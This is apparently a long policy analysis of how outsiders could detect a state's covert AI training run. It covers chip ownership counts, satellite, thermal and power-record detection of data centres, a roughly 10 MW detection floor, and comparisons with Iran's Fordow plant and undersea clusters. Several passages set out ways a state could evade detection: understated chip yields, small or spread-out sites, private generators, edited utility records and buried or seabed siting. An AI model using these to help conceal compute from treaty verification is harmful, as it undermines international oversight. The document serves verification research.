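Outsiders can count chips by owner as well as by production. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI assigns 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its worldwide count to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners whom Epoch AI does not list separately, and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Some of that mixture is easy to explain. Tesla, for example, has told investors that it has 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. Allowing for more such finds, Koopmanschap and Barten reach their estimate of a million untraceable chips.

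They treat this million as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's figures for Huawei in 2024 and 2025 (710,000) and for Nvidia's official sales to China (400,000) add up to almost exactly the Chinese share. A single site with all million chips would be nearly as large as Colossus 2, would draw 1 to 1.5 gigawatts, and could repeat the Grok 4 run in about two weeks. Many owners probably hold these chips in many places, but the total is enough for seven clusters of the example's size, so the ceiling does not rule out one.

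The ceiling may also be too low. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. These chips are presumably among the 3.36 million, because Nvidia books them as ordinary sales, often to server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. Their current owners have good reason to stay hidden, and at the top of the range the smuggled chips alone would exceed the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain.

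The total is also inexact. Epoch AI derives most of it from sellers' revenue and estimated prices, and Nvidia has published enough to test the method. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by October 2025, while the company's chief executive said three million, so the estimate was 15% too low for the best-documented seller in the industry. An error of 5% in the worldwide total would equal the whole ceiling. The count also excludes unsold stock, so a state could keep chips out of it by never selling them.

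The count also grows quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* appeared in January 2026, and a later count reached 20.2 million. The match with the Chinese sales data suggests that the later count runs to the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If a twentieth of the total were still untraced, the ceiling would pass two million by the end of the year.

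Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal what it is being used for. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them and does not track which country they are in. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a firm called Aolani Cloud. These are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, more than half of what the example run needs, and an ownership list would credit them to Aolani. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a newer dataset that estimates how five leading developers divide their computing power between research, training and running models. It helps with companies that people already watch, but it would not include a covert project.

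The ownership count gives even less protection against a state that controls the chip supply. Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle hold about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. All of it counts as traced, and all five companies are subject to US law. If the US government wanted chips for a secret training run, it could ask one of these companies, and the number of untraced chips would not change.

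### When every supplier is at home

Outsiders learn most of what they know about Huawei from foreign suppliers. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 430,000 Huawei 910C chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and 80,000 newer chips that also depend on smuggled memory. These make up a third of the total, and the sellers of that memory have records that their governments can demand. The remaining 990,000 chips use memory that China can make itself, and Epoch AI bases its count of them on estimates of factory capacity and on Huawei's own targets.

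This dependence is shrinking. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis' figures, expects CXMT to raise its high-bandwidth memory capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC are supplying more advanced production lines, although the House committee says they still lag in most kinds of equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese memory. On deliberately optimistic assumptions, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. By then a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 1% of a year's output, far less than the error in even the best possible outside estimate. Frontier runs would presumably have grown too, unless a treaty had halted them, in which case a run of Grok 4's size would still matter.

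A state that owned every step of production could hide chips by understating its yield. If a plant reported a yield of 30% when it achieved 35%, it would hide one good die in seven. At Huawei's 2025 volume, that would be nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough for the example run in under two years. An outsider estimating the yield from teardowns and gossip could hardly tell the two figures apart, since a plant's yield changes as its engineers gain experience. A mature plant with a high yield has less room to hide chips, because it discards fewer dies and observers know roughly how well it should perform.

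The plants would be much harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex, and that even a smaller one would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Outsiders would therefore know roughly how many wafers a state could process, and could assume it made as many AI chips from them as possible. For China in 2025, the crude wafer calculation gives about four million chips, five times Epoch AI's estimate of real output. A rival that planned for the higher figure would rarely underestimate China's supply, but it would have to suspect a hidden stockpile every year, even when there was none.

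## Epoch AI's map of large data centres: what satellites and power use reveal

A rival that can't count a state's chips accurately enough can look for the buildings that hold them. Large halls, power connections and cooling equipment are often visible from above. Epoch AI's map of the largest data centres covers 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts (their "IT power"). Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

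The map has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 45% on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 78%.

### How Epoch AI finds a site

Epoch AI usually starts with a lead from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database, rather than scanning whole countries. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of newly cleared land. It recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. It has also found some sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres that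 it came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

Searching without leads would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, one set of images covering ten million square kilometres, about the area of China or the United States, would cost $150 million. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite provides frequent free images, but they are only sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. An intelligence agency with its own satellites could search much more easily than a nonprofit.

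Once the researchers have a candidate, they look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof; rows of backup generators, usually diesel, beside the building; and a substation, where power arrives from the grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open grey slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China it is often inside a building, so it may not be visible. A similar hall with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

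Documents provide much of the remaining information. Data centres in the United States normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and many local governments put the applications online. These may include the number and size of the generators, the address, the owner and the building plans. Companies and their executives also disclose details, as Elon Musk has on social media about xAI's Colossus sites. Such documents can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with announcements and permits for sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found that the documents did not always match the activity on the ground.

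### From fans to chips

Having found a site, Epoch AI estimates its computing power in five steps:

1. Researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, turns these measurements into the heat that each unit can remove, in megawatts.
2. They multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead", because power supplies and lighting also produce some of the heat. The result is the IT power.
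3. To get the power of the whole site, they multiply IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.
4. They divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. For many chips they assume 1.74 times the chip's own rating. A 1,000-watt chip would then need 1,740 watts, and a 79 MW building would hold about 45,000 of them.
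5. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and divide by the H100's speed in the same format. This gives H100-equivalents.

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that cooling is "pretty useful" for estimating power. The method is uncertain because a cooling unit can remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimate was almost perfect, and elsewhere the model gave between 77% and 118% of a reference value. However, the researchers tuned the model on some of the same data, so those figures may overstate its accuracy. Epoch AI judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

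Epoch AI's researchers also compare sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of the total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and they settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The model once produced an estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was impossible for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

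The fourth step requires knowing the type of chip, which satellite images cannot show. Epoch AI usually infers it from the data centre's owner and the date. For instance, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. This is reasonable for a company whose purchases are roughly known, but an observer of a secret site would know neither who owned it nor which chips the owner had bought.

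### One site: Google in Omaha

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of $9 billion. The estimate draws on satellite images, a draft air permit and assumptions about which of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, were available when each building opened.

| Date | Stage | IT power | H100-equivalents |
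|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Land clearing begins | – | – |
| April 2024 | Building 1 running | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| November 2024 | Building 2 running | 158 MW | 88,000 |
| June 2026 | Building 3 running (estimate) | 237 MW | 199,000 |
| January 2028 | Building 4 running (projection) | 316 MW | 503,000 |
| July 2028 | Building 5 running (projection) | 395 MW | 904,000 |

On paper, the three existing buildings could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 73 days. Epoch AI assumed that the third would be working by the end of June 2026 because images from mid-May showed it nearly finished. The fourth and fifth buildings are on the list only because Google has cleared enough land for them.

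Each building has 79 MW of power, but their estimated computing power differs widely. The first adds 40,000 H100-equivalents, the third 111,000 and the fifth, if Google builds it, about 400,000. An observer who knew a building's exact power use but nothing about its chips could therefore misjudge its computing power by a factor of ten. This partly supports Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on computing infrastructure, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images show little about the type and number of chips. They also doubted that images show power use, but Epoch AI has estimated it better than they expected.

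The Omaha cooling towers show that an observer with only a picture can also overestimate a building's power. One building has seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and Epoch AI's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, which a permit confirms almost exactly. But with an overhead of between 1 and 1.2, the formula in the second step would convert that capacity to at least 175 MW of IT power, more than twice the 79 MW on the map. Google may have installed spare towers, and the permit may contain better evidence of the building's real load.

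For an observer worried about a hidden training run, overestimating is safer than underestimating. Amazon's standard data centre could lead to an underestimate because it has no obvious fans outside and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. The researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into each rack. A state that cared more about secrecy than cost could still use it with older chips or by spreading chips more thinly.

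Observers have more time to spot a data centre during construction than during a training run. Epoch AI counts a year and eight months between the foundations of Omaha's third building and its opening, about six times the length of a 100-day run. A state avoids this long exposure if it uses an existing building.

### Why absence from the map means little

The map probably misses more than half of the world's AI computing power, though most of what is missing is unlikely to be secret. Epoch AI prioritises the biggest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that many data centres under 100 MW may be too obscure for news stories or databases, and that together they could hold significant computing power. The Federation of American Scientists limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings or city blocks. The 100-day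 example run, at 145 to 215 MW, is above both limits. The nine-month run, at 54 to 80 MW, falls in the range that Epoch AI finds hard to cover.

The map also covers the United States much better than anywhere else. Texas has 14 of the 96 sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Some foreign sites appear, including one in Malaysia that is among the five largest by power, but few countries publish as many permits or have as many local reporters interested in data centres. A government project exempt from the normal permit process, or a Chinese project, might leave no paper trail. Its builders would still have to put up the hall and cooling equipment, but the researchers might have no reason to look there.

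### The 10-megawatt floor

In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. This test is the main evidence for treating 10 MW as the smallest size that satellites can detect.

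This evidence is thin. If the four misses were the only small sites, the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true floor could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites Clymer tested. If he tested ten and found them all, the classifier might still miss as many as a quarter of such sites, whereas if he tested a hundred and found them all, it would probably miss no more than 3%. They also do not report how many ordinary buildings the classifier wrongly labelled as data centres. In a country with a million large buildings, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would leave a thousand buildings to check.

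Koopmanschap and Barten support this lower limit with a separate argument about cooling. A cluster of 10,000 H100s produces about 10 MW of heat, which is too much for ordinary air conditioning. The operator would normally install cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. Such a cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers next to a small building looks odd. Smaller clusters don't need such conspicuous cooling equipment.

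| H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large arrays | Satellites find it | Hard to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on a small building | Satellites mostly find it | Nobody can rule out a hidden site |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Satellites struggle | Very hard to find |
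| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Nothing to distinguish it | Very hard to find |

Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, which might help with a data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents, but they too show only the outside of the building.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single open study, which shows that a site of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers. Deliberate hiding could make detection harder, and they describe it as under-investigated. Their argument from building size suggests one way to hide a site. Cooling towers look odd only next to a small building, and nearly half of buildings the size of a large factory already have the cooling that 10,000 chips would need.

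A site below the floor can also hold more computing power every year, as chips become more efficient. With H100s, a run the size of Grok 4's would take at least four years at 10 MW. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Omaha's fourth building, 10 MW of IT power would support about 38,000 H100-equivalents, which on paper could finish the same run in a little over a year. A state with the newest chips could therefore stay below the floor without the very long run that makes hiding so difficult. It could also spread training over several sites, which would make any search that relies on size less effective.

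### Heat

An ordinary satellite photograph may show that a data centre is finished but not whether it is running. Thermal images can show this, because working chips give off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest a more specific sign: a data centre in use may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly.

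Commercial thermal images are now sharp enough to show individual parts of a large site. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company that sells such images, released one of a site in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. It showed the heat of the cooling systems and substations, though SatVu's account is also an advertisement. The site was a bitcoin mine, and from above its heat looks much like that of a cluster training a model. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and sometimes even from other industrial buildings.

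Heat therefore works better for checking a known site than for finding a secret one. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), by the monitoring firm SynMax, describes one such check. Press reports had said a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, with six planned units of 50 MW, would be running by late 2025. SynMax suspected it was behind schedule and sent a drone with a thermal camera over it in March 2026. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone images for the same purpose.

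A controlling state could stop such flights by closing its airspace, but it could not so easily stop foreign satellites. It could order imaging companies under its own laws to withhold pictures of a site, but foreign companies and governments would still have theirs. Putting the computers underground or underwater might be more effective. A buried site has no visible hall, and Teague and colleagues point out that deep water weakens the surface heat signal of data centres on the seabed.

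### Electricity records

A data centre draws almost the same amount of electricity around the clock, while offices use much less at night than in the day. An electricity company's records would show this steady load and its size, which an analyst could use to estimate the site's computing power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes this method for finding unauthorised data centres. In principle, it can expose a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse from above.

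Detecting a data centre through its power use requires the electricity company's records. A state that controls the chip supply also owns or regulates that company, so it can declare the records secret, remove one customer from them, or list a data centre as a smelter. Foreign analysts would see only what the state released, and could not treat records showing nothing suspicious as evidence that it was hiding nothing. A government could also avoid falsifying records by supplying the site from its own generators. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively easy at any scale. They add that American policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power may make private generation look normal.

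Private generation could expose a large run, however, because it would require a power station of 145 to 215 MW, and gas turbines and their exhaust stacks are visible from above. 404 Media reported that Epoch AI's map included the turbines xAI installed in Mississippi to power Colossus 2, across the state line in Memphis. Generators for a 10 MW site would be much less conspicuous, and many hospitals and factories already have their own.

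Several other sources of information depend on the state's consent. A government can stop publishing building permits, order contractors not to talk and refuse visits to suspected sites. Baker and colleagues recommend combining satellite images with such visits, because the images can locate a building but not show what is inside. They also suggest asking the suppliers of a data centre's specialised parts for their records. This helps if the state imports its chillers and generators, because the records are then held abroad. Intercepting the site's internet traffic would reveal little, because the chips exchange their results over a network inside the building.

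### A list of suspects

Satellite images and power records can show that a large building is full of working computers. An observer then has to find the covert training run among the many ordinary data centres that look the same.

In a 2023 survey, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, a 70% confidence range. The estimate is probably too low, since the survey missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Other industries also draw power at a steady rate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW, and also mention smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals.

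Suppose that exactly one site in the world is hiding a forbidden training run, and that an observer has a complete list of sites that draw a large, steady amount of power. To keep the numbers simple, the list includes only the data centres and the American mines, which gives between 472 and 1,462 sites with nothing to hide. Suppose also that the observer's test always flags the site with the hidden run and wrongly flags 5% of the others. This test is probably more accurate than any method described so far.

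| Evidence | Innocent sites left (low to high) | Chance that a given site on the list is the covert one |
|---|---|---|
| Large flat load only | 472 to 1,462 | 0.2% to 0.07% |
| One test | 24 to 73 | 4% to 1.4% |
| Two independent tests | 1 to 4 | 46% to 21% |

An observer who accused a particular site after one excellent test would be wrong at least 24 times out of 25. Two tests would leave a handful of suspects, but a public accusation would still be more likely wrong than right. The example also assumes that a covert site exists. If the observer put the chance of that at only one in ten, the figures in the last row would fall to roughly 8% and 3%.

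These odds matter less to an intelligence agency than to a researcher who wants to publish. An agency with 73 suspected sites can investigate them one by one through informants, intercepted messages and repeated images, without accusing anyone. But the second test has to be independent of the first. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records because a site that passes one check may fail the other. If the state has edited the power records, the site that the observer is looking for will tend to pass that check.

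The chip register has the same problem. An observer who used it to rule out declared data centres would miss a covert training run at one of them, but ignoring it would mean keeping every site on the list.

There are many more data centres below the floor. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above 1 MW, which is enough power for about 1,000 H100s. A 100 kW data centre, with enough power for about 100 H100s, looks to an electricity company like any of the millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States. An agency could investigate several dozen large sites in a year, but enforcing a limit as low as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would require it to investigate tens of thousands of small ones, which would be too many.

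## Fordow and the seabed: finding sites under ground and under water

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their halls and cooling equipment. A state could avoid having a visible hall by putting the computers inside a mountain or on the seabed. Nobody has reported an underground data centre that trained a model in secret, but intelligence agencies have found other secret plants under ground. One of them, Fordow, is unusually well documented. Iran built it into a mountain near the city of Qom to enrich uranium.

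Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% at most and bombs need about 90%, but similar machines can make both. Iran's first enrichment plant, at Natanz, was secret until 2002. Once IAEA inspectors began visiting, Iran could not make bomb material there without their noticing. American officials therefore expected Iran to build a second plant in secret, and their agencies began looking for one.

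### How outsiders found the plant

Construction at the site was visible from the start. Commercial satellite images show building work there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009), written for a Washington research group, dates the second phase more closely. Images from June 2004 to June 2006 show two covered tunnel entrances and a pile of excavated earth, with hardly any change. By June 2007 there were building materials, and possibly cement stores, near the entrances.

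Time's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009) reports that the CIA noticed the mountain at Fordow in 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery there and analysts wanted to know what it was protecting. Satellites then showed extensive excavation, a Western official says in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, but Fordow was one of several suspect sites under watch at the time.

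The images did not show what the tunnels were for. Western agencies had believed the site was used for military storage, according to The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. A security consultant told Time that some analysts suspected the site was a decoy to draw attention away from work elsewhere.

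Informants and hacking seem to have settled the question of what Fordow was for. According to the New York Times investigation, a British official told Israel in April 2008 about a spy with access to Iran's nuclear secrets, who had revealed the site's purpose. The newspaper identifies the spy as Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defence minister. Britain has never confirmed this, and his family denies it. Time also mentions information from Iranian computers that Western agencies had hacked.

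American agencies did not reach "high confidence" that Fordow was an enrichment plant until early 2009. A State Department cable from that September, printed in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), says that Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges that year and that only the most senior officials of its atomic energy organisation knew about the site. If the New York Times is right about Akbari, limiting who knew did not prevent a leak from near the top of the government. Iran identified him as the source only in 2019, reportedly with Russian help, and hanged him in January 2023. Anyone who exposed a covert training run might face similar danger.

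### Seven years from tunnel to announcement

| Date | Event | Time since tunnelling began |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | First tunnelling at the site | – |
| 2006 | CIA notices the site | About 4 years |
| April 2008 | Britain passes on its spy's report | About 6 years |
| Early 2009 | American agencies reach high confidence | About 7 years |
| 25 September 2009 | The United States, Britain and France announce the find | About 7 years |
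| 26–27 October 2009 | IAEA inspects the plant | About 7 years |

These intervals assume that the first tunnels belonged to the enrichment project. Iran told the IAEA that it had built them as an emergency shelter and started on the enrichment plant only in the second half of 2007, but the building materials in the June 2007 image make that date doubtful.

Documents that Israel seized from Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 point to a much earlier start. *Summary of Report* (2019), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, matches an archive photograph and tunnel plans to the site. It concludes that construction began as early as 2002 and that the site was meant to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. On this account, outsiders took four years to notice the site and sixteen to learn its original purpose. If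 we count only from the second phase of construction, they noticed it almost at once but needed two to three years to be confident about it.

American officials watched the site without revealing it, partly because they wanted to wait until Iran could not plausibly deny that it was building a centrifuge plant. At an early stage, a tunnel could have many uses, one official explains in The White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). European governments wanted to expose the site sooner, according to Time, but the White House wanted to save the information for negotiations. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that the officials planned to raise it early in any talks with Iran.

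The officials believed Iran had learned that its secret was out. On 21 September 2009 Iran sent the IAEA a short letter about a "new pilot fuel enrichment plant", which forced the timing of the disclosure. Three days later the United States, Britain and France briefed the agency, and the next day they announced the site publicly. The White House briefed congressional leaders in the same week. For about three years, a rival's intelligence service had watched a site that the public and the international inspectors didn't know about.

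The delay did little harm at Fordow because the plant was not yet working. Inspectors found pipes and electrical cabinets but no centrifuges, and Iran said it planned to start operations in 2011. Analysts might have less time to identify a secret data centre. Google's third building in Omaha took about 20 months from foundations to opening, so a 100-day training run there could end within two years of the first concrete. If analysts needed as long as they did at Fordow, they might not reach high confidence until the training was over. An underground hall would probably take longer to build than the one in Omaha, which would give them more time.

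A halt on large training runs might also reduce what observers need to prove. The draft US–China agreement would make any unregistered cluster above 16 H100-equivalents a violation, whatever its purpose, so a rival would only need to show that the chips were there. That is still hard to do from outside if the chips are inside a mountain. The state that controls the chip supply could also respond that the site was registered but classified.

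Even a clear reporting duty can lead to argument. In 2003 Iran agreed to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. In March 2007 it announced it would return to an older rule, which required notice only six months before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the rule alone. When the three governments accused Iran of secrecy, Iran's president claimed it had given notice a year earlier than necessary.

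### How the plant compares with a data centre

Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with about 50,000 at Natanz. American officials took its small size as evidence of a weapons purpose, since 3,000 centrifuges could not fuel a power station but could enrich enough uranium for a bomb or two a year. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in centrifuge technology, as saying that a plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria.

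| | Small centrifuge plant | Training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One diesel generator | 145–215 MW |
| Cooling | Fordow had water chillers in a utilities building | Equipment to remove nearly all of that power as heat |
| Staff | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians to build it | Technicians on site throughout, plus engineers for the training code |
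| Deliveries | About 3,000 centrifuges at Fordow, and uranium | About 18,000 servers with eight H100s each, plus network and cooling equipment |
| Cost | About $20 million in 2014 | $3–5 billion per 100,000 chips |
| Material to sample | Uranium particles | None |

A large diesel generator supplies two or three megawatts, so the training run would need at least 50 of them. A large training cluster's power use is closer to that of gaseous diffusion, the enrichment technology that centrifuges replaced. Kemp notes that the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

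A cluster inside a mountain would still have to get rid of its heat. Rock conducts heat slowly, and in 100 days warmth travels only about three metres into a tunnel wall. For typical rock, absorbing 150 MW for that long would take about ten square kilometres of wall, even if the rock warmed by 20°C. The heat would have to leave through air shafts or water pipes, and thermal cameras might detect where it came out.

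Even enrichment plants, which need far less cooling, show some of this equipment. ThePrint reports that when Iran's opponents revealed Fordow in 2009, it already had support buildings outside the mountain and what looked like the start of a ventilation shaft. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Prioritizes Removal and Dispersal of Industrial Chillers at Natanz* counted 24 chillers at the site in satellite images from August 2025 and tracked their removal by truck. A buried cluster of 145,000 chips should be easier to notice than Fordow, at least once it is running. A run spread over four years, at 10 to 15 MW, would need a much smaller heat outlet, though it would still release several times the output of Kemp's generator.

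### Where the comparison fails

Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect. *Uranium Signatures* describes traces of enriched or depleted uranium in water and soil as very important signs of an enrichment plant. At Natanz in 2009, the IAEA's samples contained particles enriched to at most 4.4%, consistent with Iran's declared limit of 5%. Inspectors also took samples at Fordow. A data centre gives off only heat, noise and electromagnetic signals, which leave no record of which model its chips trained last month.

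The layout of a centrifuge plant also reveals its purpose. When inspectors first entered Fordow, they found Iranian workers stripping the pipes out of one hall and cutting away rock to enlarge it. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger equipment. According to FDD, several inspectors concluded from the size of the feed areas that Iran had designed the hall for weapons-grade uranium and was hiding this. Two weeks later the pipes were gone. The same racks in a data hall can do both permitted and forbidden work, so an inspector would depend on logs and saved files, which the operator could delete much faster than Iran could remove pipes.

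Exposure also does more damage to an enrichment plant than to a data centre, because the plant has to keep running to be useful, while the data centre has served its purpose once the training run ends. After Fordow was exposed, Iran could no longer use it as a secret site and had to accept inspections there, and Israeli and American strikes damaged the plant in June 2025, according to Iran Watch.

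The most important difference between Fordow and a secret project by a state that controls the chip supply is who inspects. The IAEA was independent of Iran, and its inspectors were inside Fordow 35 days after Iran's letter. They confirmed that the plant matched the design information foreign governments had supplied. If the suspect state ran the inspections itself, those governments would have no neutral inspectors to send.

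### A training run on the seabed

An underwater site would have no tunnels or air shafts. Teague and colleagues (2026) examine whether a state could train a model on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether anyone would notice. Such a cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW. They assume it would be housed in 75 to 100 sealed steel capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

No existing underwater data centre comes close to this. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers, drawing 0.24 MW, on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the company formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese firm Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan and a partly submerged site near Shanghai, which was using 2.3 MW in May 2026.

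Power and cooling would be easy, since submarine cables already carry gigawatts and the sea absorbs the heat. Maintenance would be much harder. Fewer than 1% of Natick's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, partly because the capsule contained dry nitrogen and no people. But nobody could repair a failure until a ship raised the capsule. Large training clusters also suffer constant faults in their optical connections, which nitrogen does not prevent. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could cope with these failures by installing a great deal of spare equipment, but only if it valued secrecy over efficiency, because this would be expensive and slow.

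### What heat and sound would reveal

A satellite could detect the cluster's heat only if the heat warmed the water's surface. The study estimates this warming by dividing the heat output by the product of the water's heat capacity, the speed of the current, the width of the cluster and the depth over which the water mixes. In a calm lake or inlet, 150 MW would warm the surface detectably, by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when less of the water mixes. On most open coasts the current would carry the heat away, and the warming would be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C.

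The available sensors do not help much. Landsat's thermal images have a resolution of 100 metres, so the whole cluster might cover only a few pixels. SatVu's newer satellite is much sharper, but it cannot measure absolute sea temperature accurately in the band it uses. Researchers have followed the warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant produced 5,900 MW and released its heat at the surface. The study may be a little pessimistic about detection, because repeated images, where clouds allowed them, would help to distinguish an anomaly that stays in one place for months from the effects of weather.

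Sound travels further, and the capsules' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. The study estimates the hum at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale, measured one metre away, compared with about 156 for an offshore wind turbine. With background noise of about 75 decibels, the hum could lose 52 to 72 decibels and still be audible, which gives a range of 3 to 60 kilometres. Shallow water causes higher losses than this simple calculation assumes, so Teague and colleagues estimate a range of 5 to 20 kilometres.

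A coastal state's territorial sea is 22 kilometres wide, so most listening devices would have to sit inside it. The US Navy's network of underwater microphones for tracking submarines works over hundreds of kilometres, but it relies on a deep layer of water that sound from a shallow coast barely reaches. A foreign government would need the state's consent to place sensors there, or would have to take the risk of placing them secretly.

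Hearing the hum would not identify its source either, because ships' generators, wind farms, oil platforms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. To confirm a data centre, observers would probably need a small robotic submarine with sonar, which could image the whole site in a few passes. An alert host could hear the sonar, and the study concludes that a treaty would need to explicitly permit such surveys. A host that refused a survey would look suspicious.

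### Why the building work is easiest to see

Ordinary satellite cameras and radar cannot detect a working cluster at about 35 metres, the depth of today's capsules. Sunlight fades too quickly in seawater, and radar pulses do not return from submerged objects. But both can detect the ships and shipyards, and radar works at night and through cloud.

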